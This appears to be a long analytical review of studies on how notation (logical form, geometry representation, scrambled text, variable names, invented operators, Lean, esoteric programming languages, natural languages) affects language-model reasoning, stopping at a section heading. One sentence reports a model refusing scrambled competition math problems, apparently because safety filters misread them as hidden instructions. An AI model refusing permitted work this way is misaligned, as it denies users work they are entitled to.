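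*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* includes a control for wording. It rewrites each of 350 base questions in four ways, and for most questions one of the four is a light rephrasing labelled "passive voice". GPT-5.4-mini got both the original and the rephrased question right 98.7 percent of the time. For the contrapositive, which turns "if A then B" into "if not B then not A", the figure was 72.4 percent. This is good evidence that changing the logical form lowers accuracy more than changing a few words does.

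However, the control changes the wording much less than the contrapositive it is supposed to match. In one example, the control turns "Is the ground wet?" into "Is the ground made wet?", while the contrapositive replaces the whole rule "if it is raining, then the ground is wet". The contrapositive also makes the inference longer. With the original rule, a solver who knows that it is raining can immediately conclude that the ground is wet. With "if the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", the solver has to suppose that the ground is not wet, infer that it isn't raining, and notice the contradiction. GPT-5.4-mini scored 100 percent on 50 questions testing De Morgan's laws, so it must be able to handle some logical equivalences.

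Some of the double negation questions are also ambiguous in English. The benchmark expects "yes" to "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" when the ground is wet. In conversation, "is it not the case that" usually invites the listener to agree with what comes next, so a person who knew the ground was wet might well say "no". GPT-5.4-mini scored 84.6 percent on double negation, and some of its errors may come from that reading.

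### Geometry in three forms

*Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry* (Jawandhia, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests eleven models on 158 problems from Indian school textbooks, each stated in three ways. The Euclidean form describes lengths, angles and shapes in words. The coordinate form places points on a plane, and the vector form uses arrows with components and operations on them. Gemini Pro wrote many of the variants, and a panel of experts checked them. Each model answered every version once, with the randomness turned off.

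The study's main measure is joint accuracy, which Jawandhia and colleagues call Invariance@3. It is the share of problems that a model solves in all three forms tested (Euclidean, coordinate and vector). Every problem that counts toward joint accuracy is also solved in vector form, so joint accuracy can't be higher than accuracy in vector form. The same holds for the other two forms, so joint accuracy can't be higher than the model's accuracy in its weakest form.

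The counts for two models show what the measure picks up. Claude Haiku 4.5 has 157 problems because one is missing from its results.

| Forms solved | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 63 | 7 |
| Euclidean and coordinate only | 11 | 8 |
| Euclidean and vector only | 6 | 4 |
| Coordinate and vector only | 2 | 3 |
| Euclidean only | 14 | 14 |
| Coordinate only | 6 | 4 |
| Vector only | 2 | 7 |
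| None | 53 | 111 |

Claude solved 63 + 6 + 2 + 2 = 73 problems in vector form, so its joint accuracy could not have exceeded 73/157, or 46.5 percent. The actual figure was 63/157, or 40.1 percent. Claude also solved most of those 73 problems in the other forms, and its largest group of failures was the 53 problems it got wrong every time.

Only the problems that Claude solved in one form and missed in the other help test whether the form mattered. Claude solved 25 problems (11 + 14) only in Euclidean form and 4 (2 + 2) only in vector form. If the two forms were equally hard, each of these 29 problems would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 10,000 tries (McNemar's test). Luck is therefore a poor explanation for Claude's gap.

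The evidence for the other models is mixed. All eleven more often solved a problem only in its Euclidean form than only in its vector form, with 209 cases against 81 in total. The difference was statistically significant for six models and just short of significant for Llama. But Jawandhia and colleagues ran 33 such tests, some of which will look significant by chance. Three results remain significant after a strict correction for this: the gaps between Euclidean and vector forms for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the gap between Euclidean and coordinate forms for Qwen2.5 7B.

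Llama's joint accuracy of 0.044, the lowest in the study, mainly reflects weak geometry, although the abstract presents it as a sign of fragile performance. Llama failed 111 of the 158 problems in all three forms. It solved only 21 in vector form, so its joint accuracy would have been 0.133 even if it had solved those same problems in every form. Llama also showed some instability, solving only 7 of those 21 problems in all forms, compared with 63 of 73 for Claude. Without repeated runs, there is no way to tell how much of this instability comes from the form and how much from a weak model getting a few answers right by luck.

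A longer calculation could explain much of the vector gap. For a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12, the Euclidean form needs one calculation for the area, ½ × 5 × 12 = 30. For the vector form, Jawandhia and colleagues count six subtractions to find two sides as differences between points, six multiplications and three subtractions to take their cross product, and three squares and a square root to find its length. Claude solved 73 problems with vectors and 94 without, a ratio of 0.78. If every vector problem took 20 extra operations, an error rate of about 1.3 percent per operation would produce that ratio.

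Jawandhia and colleagues controlled for question length and symbol density, and the form still made a significant difference for 8 of the 11 models. They did not control for solution length, which they say they had no way to isolate. They also report that models often state the right vector formula and then make a sign error while expanding it, which looks more like a failure to compute correctly than a failure to understand what a vector is.

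### Converting the problem first

If a model already knows the geometry and only the vector notation hinders it, it should do better after translating the problem into Euclidean form. Jawandhia and colleagues asked six models to translate the problem in one pass and solve it in a second.

| Model | Euclidean, direct (%) | Euclidean, two passes (%) | Vector, direct (%) | Vector, two passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
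| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 | 95 | 45 | 97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 | 94 | 46 | 96 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 45 | 91 | 35 | 88 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77 | 87 | 72 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32 | 77 | 23 | 78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 23 | 13 | 16 |

Jawandhia and colleagues emphasize Gemini's 52-point gain on the vector problems, which they take as confirmation that its earlier failures came from the form of the problems and not from an inability to solve them. But Gemini also gained 37 points on the Euclidean problems, where there was nothing to convert. Whatever caused that improvement presumably helped with the vector problems too, so conversion would explain only about 15 of the 52 points. The corresponding figures are 16 points for Claude, 10 for Qwen, 7 for DeepSeek, 4 for GPT-OSS and 1 for Llama. Even these estimates are uncertain, because the gap between two scores has to shrink as both approach 100 percent,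 whatever raised them.

Results on individual problems support the same conclusion. In the direct test, Gemini failed 53 problems in all three forms. With two passes, it solved 150 of the 158 problems in every form, a joint accuracy of 0.948. Those 150 must include at least 45 of the 53 it had failed, now solved even in the Euclidean form, so notation can't have been the only obstacle on those problems.

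One possible explanation is that the second pass gave the models more room to reason. Another is the direct test's strict answer format. Replies had to be in JSON, a format for structured data, with the reasoning in a single string with no literal line breaks. Under the instructions, any violation would count as wrong. Gemma 2 9B gave a valid reply for only 110 of the 158 problems.

GPT-5.2's results in the direct test also suggest a grading problem. It gave the same answer in all three forms on 129 problems (81.6 percent), but its joint accuracy was only 46.2 percent (73 problems). On the remaining 56 problems, it gave the same answer three times and received no credit. GPT-5.2 might have made the same mistake in every form, but that would be surprising on school problems, since the much smaller Qwen later solved more than three quarters of them. A bad answer key is also unlikely if Gemini's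 95 percent was graded against the same one. A script that recorded every unreadable answer as the same blank would produce this pattern. Jawandhia and colleagues don't say how many replies were unreadable, though they reviewed 15 to 20 percent of all answers and corrected many format errors by hand.

The two-pass results also contain a contradiction. Jawandhia and colleagues define consistency as the share of problems on which a model gives the same answer in all three forms, whether right or wrong. They prove that consistency can't be lower than joint accuracy, because three correct answers all match the answer key and therefore each other. Yet Gemini's two-pass consistency is 0.812, well below its joint accuracy of 0.948, and consistency is also lower than joint accuracy for every other model except Llama.

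The most likely cause is that the two measures used different rules for matching answers. A grader could accept both 1/2 and 0.5 as correct, while a script that compares the text would count them as different. In the direct test, consistency is higher than joint accuracy for all eleven models, as it should be, so the matching rules may have changed between the two tests. If the two-pass answers were graded more leniently, part of the improvement comes from the grading rather than from better geometry.

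### Comparing a change of notation with a paraphrase

A researcher can separate the effects of wording and notation by varying both on the same problems. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) does this for question formats such as multiple choice and open answers. It uses three paraphrases of each question in each format, and counts the question as solved in that format only if the model gets at least two of the three right.

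Atta-Duncan compared changes in wording with changes in notation. Five models answered 120 word problems, each in three versions. In one condition, the wording varied but the numbers and units stayed the same. In the other, the wording stayed the same but the notation varied, with conversions from decimals to fractions, metres to centimetres, and fractions to percentages. Each model ran at two randomness settings, which gave 1,200 sets of three answers per condition. Answers differed within 15 sets when the wording changed and within 122 sets when the notation changed.

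This is some of the clearest evidence that a notation gap can be more than sensitivity to wording. The models, the problems and the number of answers were the same in both conditions, and a program generated the versions so that their answers were exactly equal. But the gap could also arise because one version needs a longer calculation. One problem asks for the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. Mistral Small 4 correctly multiplied 11 by 330 but then answered "3630 meters". It failed at the conversion, which the version with lengths in metres doesn't require. Judging by its error rates in the main experiment, mistakes of this kind could account for about a third of the 122 sets.

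Fractions are a better test because the units stay the same, although adding 3/4 and 2/5 still takes different steps from adding 0.75 and 0.4. In the main experiment, with 1,000 problems in each format, Mistral scored 9.3 points lower with fractions than with decimals, and the Qwen models scored between 6 and 8 points lower. GPT-OSS 20B, the only one of the five models running in a reasoning mode, did as well with fractions as with decimals.

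## Whether the gaps close in stronger models that reason at length

If stronger models did equally well in every notation, the argument over weaker ones would be much less interesting. The three views lead to different predictions about stronger models.

If a model's competence is tied to the notation, better training gives it more patterns, so gaps should close for notations that are common in the training text and persist for rare or invented ones, however much the model writes before it answers. If the model understands the concept and the notation only makes it harder to apply, a model with room to rewrite the problem should close the gap even in a notation it has never seen, but should need extra text to do so. If understanding comes in degrees, gaps should narrow unevenly, but almost any result would fit that prediction.

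When a model becomes equally accurate in both notations, it may use the same number of tokens for each, or it may still need more for the unfamiliar one. Accuracy scores alone don't distinguish these cases.

### Scrambled competition problems

Golikov and colleagues ran eight models on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, in ordinary text and under their 13 reversible transformations. Accuracy fell by an average of 3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 53 percent for Nemotron-7B and 47 percent for Qwen3-30B, two models with openly available weights. Both of these did well on the problems in ordinary text, so lack of mathematical skill doesn't explain their drops in accuracy.

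Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52 percent, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassify scrambled text as an attempt to hide forbidden instructions. The benchmark counts refusals as wrong answers, even though they aren't evidence about the model's mathematical ability.

The direction of the text made a large difference. In two of the transformations, the problem snakes back and forth across a grid, either row by row or column by column. Here is "A man rides a bus out of town." in both layouts:

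```
By rows:      By columns:
A man ride    A r a of .
uo sub a s     nis suotn
t of town.    madebut ow
```

On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99 percent with rows and 65 percent with columns, while Qwen3 scored 16 percent with rows and about 1 percent with columns. Golikov and colleagues suggest that models are biased towards reading from left to right, as in their training text. Tokenization probably contributes too. The row layout keeps many words whole, though every other line runs backwards. The column layout breaks up nearly every word and creates false ones, such as "made" and "but" in the bottom line. A tokenizer may turn these into single tokens, and the model then has to recover the letters inside them.

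Some failures may come from the limit of 32,000 tokens per answer, since unfinished answers counted as wrong. When the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens per answer and got nothing right. That average is close to the limit, so many of its answers were probably cut off. A higher limit might not have helped much, because Golikov and colleagues describe these long answers as unproductive loops. Qwen3 averaged only 13,000 tokens on the column layout, so the limit is a less likely explanation for its failures there.

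Long reasoning can also hurt performance. In a separate experiment, Golikov and colleagues put several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Every open-weight model did worse on that problem than when it was given alone. A model that spends thousands of tokens restoring a text before solving the problem may similarly do worse, even if it restores the text perfectly.

Scrambling a problem, like changing its notation, changes the tokens and leaves the answer the same. But unscrambling is mechanical, so a model that restores the English before solving the problem shows only that it can solve problems in English. GPT-5.4's small drop is good evidence that awkward text rarely stops a strong model from solving a problem, but it doesn't show that the model understands mathematics independently of notation.

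### Renamed variables

If only the names of the variables change, a model doesn't have to decode anything. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) renamed the variables in all 1,051 problems set in the Putnam, an American university competition, between 1938 and 2024. In a problem about a buoy, the volume V, radius r and height h become "volume", "radius" and "altitude" in the descriptive version, and "calendar", "monument" and "daybreak" in a version with unrelated words. A misleading version calls the volume "surfacearea", and a garbled one calls it "mnbvcxza". The table shows five of the 18 models they tested.

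| Model | Original names (%) | Descriptive (%) | Misleading (%) | Garbled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 75.2 | 72.8 | 72.9 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1 | 59.0 | 55.9 | 55.2 |
| o3 | 51.5 | 52.8 | 49.5 | 46.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5 | 23.0 | 21.7 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Garbled names lower the first four models' scores by about 5 points each, so the gap doesn't close when measured in points. But weaker models have fewer points to lose, so the same drop is a larger share of their original score. That share is 28 percent for GPT-4o, 19 percent for Claude Opus 4, and between 7 and 9 percent for the other three. Measured this way, the gap is much smaller in stronger models, though it doesn't disappear.

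Hao and colleagues also report that, after renaming, the median model missed 40 percent of the problems it had solved with the original names. If a model at Claude Opus 4's level lost 40 percent of its solved problems and gained no others, its score would fall to about 16 percent, yet Claude Opus 4's score never fell below 21 percent. Models must also have solved many problems after renaming that they had missed before, as one would expect from rerunning a model on problems near the limit of its ability. Each model answered each version only once in the main experiment, so we can't compare the 40 percent with the share of solved problems a model would miss on a rerun with the original names.

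A follow-up experiment also suggests that the names were often not the real obstacle. Hao and colleagues took problems that a model had solved in their original form but failed after renaming, and gave it the beginning of a correct solution. An expert's opening steps helped, but those from the model's own earlier solution, with the new names substituted, made no reliable difference. If the model had only lost track of what the new names stood for, its own steps should probably have helped too.

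The paper's main conclusion, that the gap doesn't close in stronger models, concerns a different kind of rewriting, which keeps the plan of the proof but changes the setting and the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.9 points lower on these rewritten problems, but they aren't equivalent to the originals, and many are harder. Another language model, which wasn't told which version was the original, rated the rewritten one harder in 487 of the 1,051 pairs. On the 537 pairs it rated equally hard, the average loss was 3.4 points, compared with at most 2.0 for renaming.

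Hao and colleagues later tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 100 of the problems. Renaming lowered its score by between 3.5 and 11.8 points. Only the drop with garbled names was statistically significant, and it would not remain so after a strict correction for testing four kinds of name. Hao and colleagues excluded calls that returned no valid answer, whereas Golikov and colleagues counted unfinished answers as failures. If the unfamiliar form produces more unfinished answers, excluding them makes the gap look smaller and counting them makes it look larger.

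### Invented operators and the cost in tokens

Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, measured accuracy and length. Their problems use logical operators, rules that combine two true-or-false values into one. Each problem includes a complete table of results for its operator, and the model must work out the value of a chain such as ((A op B) op C) op D.

The four familiar operators were AND, OR, IF-THEN and XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two values is true. Four less common ones had invented names, such as BLIF, which is true only when its first value is true and its second is false. A ninth, ZENT, was XOR under an invented name. The table shows accuracy and average tokens per answer on five-step chains.

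| Model | Familiar | Less common, invented names | ZENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5%, 141 tokens | 99.5%, 343 tokens | 100%, 357 tokens |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5%, 199 tokens | 98.5%, 272 tokens | 96%, 279 tokens |
| o3-mini | 100%, 227 tokens | 100%, 630 tokens | 98%, 375 tokens |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.5%, 103 tokens | 87.5%, 124 tokens | 96%, 241 tokens |

Three of the four models had almost no gap in accuracy, but all of them wrote more when the operator had an invented name.

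AND and OR chains are easy to guess, as well as familiar. GPT-4o answered every one with a single token, which Rao and colleagues take as a sign that it retrieved the answer from memory. But a five-step chain joins six values, and an AND chain is true only if all six are true. This happens in one of 64 random chains, so a model that always replied "False" would be right 98 percent of the time. XOR and ZENT make a fairer comparison because they are the same function under different names. GPT-4o averaged 187 tokens for XOR and 357 for ZENT, with about the same accuracy, so the extra computation clearly hid a gap.

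The gap reappears when a model writes less. On two-step chains, GPT-4o answered questions about TARN, which is true only when both values are false, in about 5 tokens and got 36 percent right. On three-step chains, it wrote 321 tokens and got 98 percent right. When Rao and colleagues made it look up every step in the table, its score on the two-step chains rose by 62 points. They also found that a 256-token limit made scores appear to collapse by 30 to 54 points, because it cut off the longer answers that the invented operators required.

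These results favour the view that the notation gets in the way, but Llama's don't fit it well. At eight and nine steps, Llama scored 28 points lower on the less common operators than on the familiar ones, but it scored 96 and 92 percent on ZENT. It could evidently handle a new name for a rule it knew, but had trouble when the rule was also unusual. Some errors by other models look like the result of applying a familiar operator instead of the new one. DREM is true when its two values are the same, but in all 14 of Claude Sonnet 4's errors on two-step DREM chains, its answer was the one AND would have given.

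A new name can also lower Claude's accuracy even when its written reasoning is right. In one run with seven-step chains, Claude got all 50 XOR problems right but only 41 of 50 ZENT problems. In each of the nine failures, it correctly worked out that the last step was true and then answered "False". It made the same mistake on 15 IF-THEN problems, so the unfamiliar name can't be the whole cause. When Rao and colleagues showed Claude 31 such chains in new conversations and asked what the last step had produced, it answered correctly every time. These are clearly failures of performance, and they can occur only when a model writes out its reasoning before answering.

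### Proofs in a new language and in Lean

Models can also learn a small formal language from the prompt and write proofs in it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested this with NDL, a language for elementary logic whose description fits in a prompt. A program checks every step of each proof. On a basic set of 400 problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94 percent, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 35 percent. On MATH 500, a benchmark of ordinary mathematics questions, the same models scored within four points of each other, at 91, 91.5 and 87.6 percent.

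The two tests contain different problems, so the difference between GPT-4.1's scores isn't a notation gap. But the strongest of the three models could write correct proofs in a language it had to learn from a short description. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can reason only in notations they have practised heavily, although NDL's style of proof, natural deduction, is standard textbook material.

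The checker ignores small errors in form and looks for the first real mistake. Using it, Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often had a sound plan for a proof but made errors carrying it out. Models also wrote inferences that they rejected as invalid when asked about them separately. In those cases, they could apply the rule when judging an inference but did not apply it when writing one.

Lean is a much larger language, in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that no prompt could teach it adequately, because it has thousands of predefined lemmas and tactics (commands that carry out part of a proof). A model that fails in Lean may have a good argument but be unable to name the lemma it needs.

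Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026), in *MathAdv*, tested models on undergraduate and graduate mathematics in several formats. GPT-5.4 proved 10.6 percent of the problems in Lean. It gave the right answer to 64.2 percent of a smaller set of questions in ordinary language, and picked the most useful theorem from a list 82.9 percent of the time. (The Lean percentages fit a total of 320 problems, although only 298 have Lean statements, so they may be slightly too low.)

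The gap between the Lean and ordinary-language versions overstates the effect of notation, because the tasks differ. One Lean problem requires a proof of a formula for the average time a random walk takes to reach either of two limits. The ordinary-language version requires only the formula, and a model can find a correct formula without being able to prove it. A fair comparison would require proofs of the same statements in prose and a reliable way to grade them.

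Goedel-Prover-SFT, a model trained to write Lean proofs, shows the opposite pattern. It matched GPT-5.4's 10.6 percent in Lean but answered only 4.9 percent of the questions in ordinary language. It chose the right theorem 21.2 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing among five options. A hint in English about which theorem to use made its Lean proofs worse. These results come as close as any here to showing competence tied to one notation, though specialized training may also have damaged the model's general ability to follow instructions and answer questions.

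GPT-5.4 did better in Lean when it worked in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where it could search Lean's library and read the checker's error messages. It proved 21 problems that it had failed without these tools, mostly with short proofs. Yuan and colleagues conclude that an agent helps most when the model can already find the main idea but has difficulty writing it in valid Lean. This supports the view that notation was an obstacle on those 21 problems, but most of the others remained unproved. The researchers also restated 30 problems to test robustness. GPT-5.4 solved two only in the original form and one only in the new form, which is too few to show a difference.

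Proofs of the same theorem in prose and in Lean would be better evidence if the same model wrote both. If people or a second system translated the prose proof into Lean, the pair shows only that the argument can be formalized. Even a single model may need many failed attempts and many rounds of feedback from the checker to get from one proof to the other, so the effort required matters here too.

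### Rare programming languages

The largest gap closed within a few months without a change of model. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave models 80 short programming tasks, such as adding two numbers or counting primes. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript, but scores were between 0 and 11 percent on the same tasks in five esoteric languages, which are strange by design and rare in public code. Brainfuck, for example, has eight commands that move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count, and Shakespeare programs are written as plays. The prompt included each language's documentation, and the models had to reply with code alone.

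These scores can't show that a model doesn't understand addition or prime numbers. The task is always stated in English, and only the programming language of the answer changes. The esoteric languages are also much harder to write in. A Brainfuck programmer has to build even a simple addition out of steps of one, so a correct program can be very long. GPT-5.4's Brainfuck programs were usually valid but often did the wrong thing, while its Whitespace programs were hardly ever valid.

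Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, then tested models as agents on the same tasks. The agents could edit files, run programs any number of times and submit up to three answers. The table compares the percentage of tasks solved by two models tested in both studies.

| Language | GPT-5.4, code only | GPT-5.4, agent | Kimi K2.5, code only | Kimi K2.5, agent |
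|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | 0 | 100 | 0 | 31.3 |
| Shakespeare | 2.5 | 100 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5 | 100 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Brainfuck | 2.5 | 98.8 | 0 | 5.0 |

A conclusion drawn from GPT-5.4's first set of scores would have been badly wrong. Tools alone don't explain the improvement, since Kimi improved much less with them. The EsoLang-Bench website also reports that agents with interpreters scored no more than 13.8 percent in Brainfuck.

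The logs show that the best agents often avoided writing Brainfuck and Befunge-98 directly and instead wrote Python programs to generate the code. On one task, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program by hand, and it failed. Claude then wrote a Python generator, which produced a 24,500-byte program that passed every test.

When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, GPT-5.4's score in Brainfuck fell from 79 of 80 tasks to 29, and Claude's fell from 64 to 27. GPT-5.4 had solved only 2 when it had to reply with code alone, so being able to run and correct programs also helped a lot. GPT-5.4 solved 77 tasks with generators written in JavaScript instead of Python, and 79 with generators in Rust.

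More computation doesn't account for the difference between strong and weak agents. On the first 20 Brainfuck tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved more than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 and used fewer output tokens. Allowing more test runs left Claude Haiku 4.5 near zero. Telling Sonnet to write a generator left its score at 12 out of 80, but it could use the method once someone had built the difficult parts. Giving it a library of working Python helper functions raised its score to 64.

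GPT-5.4 still does its Brainfuck programming largely in Python, and its score fell by 50 tasks when it had to write Brainfuck directly. Someone who thinks competence is tied to notation can reply that this supports their view. But to write the generator, GPT-5.4 had to work out for itself what each Brainfuck command does and how to build ordinary operations from those commands, which is conversion in Duval's sense rather than transcription.

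## Whether what is learned in one notation carries over to another

When a model does well in a notation, outsiders usually can't tell how much of that notation it was trained on. GPT-5.4's pretraining data, for example, may have included many Brainfuck programs or hardly any. Researchers who train a model themselves can avoid this problem by teaching it a skill in one notation and measuring whether it also improves in notations they left out. Transfer is an improvement in one notation caused by training in another.

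If a model's competence is tied to notation, training in one notation should improve its performance only in that notation. Performance should improve in every notation if the model uses the same concept for all of them and training gives it a better grasp of that concept. A lack of transfer is still ambiguous, because practice also improves how well the model reads the notation. A model that already knew how to add might learn only to read the invented symbols it was trained on, which would not improve its sums in ordinary digits.

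### Planning a salad in three notations

Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, ran the most direct test of this kind. Each problem is to find the shortest time in which a plan can be completed with unlimited resources, when some steps can happen at the same time. In one, preparing a salad takes 30 minutes, making the dressing takes 10, and dressing and serving the salad takes 5 and must come last. One person can make the dressing while another prepares the salad, so the answer is 30 + 5 = 35 minutes. In general, the answer is the total time of the longest chain of steps that must follow one another.

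In the graph version of this problem, the model gets a list of which step leads to which, with the time for each, and must find the longest path from start to end. In the code version, it gets a Python function that finds longest paths and the same graph, with steps named by arbitrary numbers such as 639, and must state what the function returns.

All three versions have the same answer, but the prose version also requires the solver to realize that the shortest time is the longest path. In the graph version, the task is to find the longest path, and the code version also supplies the method. Practice on graphs therefore leaves out this step, much as practice on x/20 + x/3 = 6 leaves out the concept of speed.

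Lin and colleagues trained eight small models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, on 1,364 problems in one notation and then tested them on 225 new problems in all three. They used four training methods:

- In plain fine-tuning, the model learns from problems paired with bare answers.
- In distillation, it imitates correct reasoning written by a larger model.
- In STaR, it writes its own solutions, trains on those that reach the right answer, and repeats the process ten times.
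- In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, it writes 16 answers to each problem and earns a reward for each one that is correct and properly formatted.

Training generally improved scores in the notation it used, and GRPO improved them most. But none of the methods reliably improved prose scores when the training problems were graphs or code, and some scores fell. Larger models within this range showed the same pattern.

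In a further experiment, Lin and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on physics or mathematics problems written in prose or Python. The table gives the percentage of correct answers they reported.

| Trained on | Physics, prose | Physics, code | Mathematics, prose | Mathematics, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, prose | 47.5 | 49.0 | 27.5 | 31.5 |
| Physics, code | 28.0 | 59.5 | 31.0 | 41.5 |
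| Mathematics, prose | 15.5 | 46.0 | 40.5 | 48.5 |
| Mathematics, code | 18.0 | 42.5 | 24.0 | 58.5 |

The model trained on physics in code solved 59.5 percent of the physics problems in code but only 28 percent in prose. The two models trained on mathematics solved 15.5 and 18 percent of the physics problems in prose, so some of the physics learned in code may have carried over, unless the mathematics training made those two models worse at physics. The table has no scores from before training, which would show whether it did. There is no similar sign of transfer in mathematics, where the model trained in code did worse on the prose problems than either model trained on physics.

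The code versions also seem much easier, probably because the program already contains the formula. A model trained only on mathematics in prose solved 46 percent of the physics problems in code, three times its score on physics in prose.

Lin and colleagues conclude that current training often teaches surface patterns instead of general procedures. Their sample answers suggest a narrower problem, which is that the model failed to recognize when a story called for finding a longest path. One problem lists six steps for a first fishing trip, of which only two, buying a rod and buying bait, can overlap. After training on graphs, the model added up all six times and got 85 minutes, although the right answer is 80. Because it never looked for a longest path, the example can't show whether it would have found one.

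### Graphs first, then prose

Lin and colleagues then trained the same small Qwen model with GRPO in two stages. A step is one update of the model's parameters. The dialect column shows scores on the same test problems rewritten in African American English.

| Training | Prose (%) | Dialect (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, 40 steps | 53.8 | – |
| Prose, 80 steps | 69.8 | 50.7 |
| Graph 40, then prose 40 | 78.2 | 57.3 |
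| Prose 40, then graph 40 | 43.1 | 16.9 |
| Code 40, then prose 40 | 38.2 | – |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 78.2 | 72.4 |

This result is hard to reconcile with the view that competence is tied to notation. If graphs and prose drew on separate skills, the 40 steps of training on graphs would not have helped, and the third model should have scored near 53.8 percent. It scored 78.2 percent, higher than even the model trained on prose for all 80 steps. What it learned from graphs apparently carried over, but only after some training on prose.

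A sample answer suggests that the model carried over the skill of comparing paths, which the graph problems teach. Before mowing a lawn, someone has to check the fuel, which takes 5 minutes, and the parts, which takes 15. The model trained only on prose followed the chain through the fuel check and answered 75 minutes. The model trained first on graphs worked out both chains, compared them, and correctly answered 85.

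The model did worse at prose after starting with code than after 40 steps of prose alone, so early practice in a formal notation isn't always useful. Lin and colleagues point out that the model learned little from the code problems. Mixing graphs and prose from the start also gave 38.2 percent. They describe the budgets as equal, but they report 40 steps for the mixture and 80 for the two stages. The two-stage method made almost no difference with plain fine-tuning. With the larger Olmo 2 7B, it raised the prose score from 61.3 to 63.1 percent, a difference of four problems out of 225, and the dialect score by 13.8 points.

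The model trained in the reverse order ended at 43.1 percent. This low score is better evidence of forgetting than of a missing general concept of the task, because neural networks often lose an old skill when training moves on to something else. Such a model scores about 53.8 percent after 40 steps of prose, so the later training on graphs apparently made it fail about 24 problems that it could have solved. It also solved only half of the prose problems it had trained on.

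Lin and colleagues explain the successful transfer as a form of analogy. They compared two predictors of whether the model would solve a test problem. The first was how closely the problem's structure matched a few of the training problems the model had mastered, and the second was how many of the mastered problems resembled it at all. For prose after the two-stage training, the first predictor's correlation with success was 0.265 and the second's was 0.245. Each figure is the best of nine or ten settings, so the difference is too small to decide between the two explanations.

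It is unclear how far these results apply to large models. Lin and colleagues left them out because they already did reasonably well without extra training, as GPT-4o's score shows. They studied how small models respond to narrow training, in which one kind of problem recurs in nearly the same layout. A model can improve on such a set by adapting to the layout. It has less opportunity to do that in pretraining, which covers many layouts and often presents the same content in several.

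The dialect scores support this caution. The two-stage model matched GPT-4o on the standard wording, but it lost 21 points in dialect while GPT-4o lost only 6. Lin and colleagues believe that people, unlike their models, can transfer a procedure after very little exposure. People often don't, however, as with the children in Kolkata and Delhi.

### Natural languages as forms of one problem

Most pretraining text is in a few languages, so the question of transfer also arises when a model does arithmetic in other languages. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 grade-school word problems into templates in 15 languages and filled in each template 20 times with different details, producing 30,000 problems. Native speakers checked the translations and adapted currencies and units. The study is observational. Enevoldsen and colleagues infer transfer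 from which models do well in which languages, and did not teach a model arithmetic in one language and test it in another.

Model size was the strongest predictor of success, followed by the amount of text available in the language. Each additional standard deviation of text roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer, and reasoning at length helped nearly as much. Each standard deviation of grammatical distance from English lowered the odds by about a fifth. Together, these effects mean that a model with 32 billion parameters performs about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English.

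Increasing model size and adding reasoning both narrowed the gap between languages with a lot of text and those with little, which fits what happens with other notations in stronger models. Neither helped much with languages that are grammatically distant from English. Text in those languages also splits into more tokens, and the two properties are so closely correlated that the study's results don't show which one causes the difficulty.

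A model that solves a word problem in English but not in Marathi probably has trouble with the language rather than the arithmetic, but Enevoldsen and colleagues argue that reading can't fully explain such failures. They checked whether models picked out the right numbers, then got the intermediate results, and then got the answer. The effect of scarce training text in a language grew at each stage.

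That doesn't fully rule out reading errors. A model could pick out the right numbers and still read "three more" as "three times", and the mistake would appear only in the intermediate results. Part of the gap in final answers comes from formatting. The models put their answer in the required box 94.5 percent of the time in German and 77.1 percent in Marathi, and an answer the grader couldn't find counted as wrong.

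Changing the numbers in a problem caused a different kind of failure. On average, models scored 3.14 points lower on the filled-in templates than on the original problems. This drop had no detectable relation to a model's overall accuracy, the amount of text in the language or the distance from English, although it should have been largest where models are weakest if both failures came from the same shallow patterns. It was smallest in English, at 1.7 points, and largest in Russian, at 5.5, though the estimates for single languages are imprecise. Memorized answers are an unlikely cause, because the published originals are in English and the drop should then have been largest there. A benchmark that only changes the numbers therefore can't replace one that changes the notation.

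### Whether learning code improves reasoning in prose

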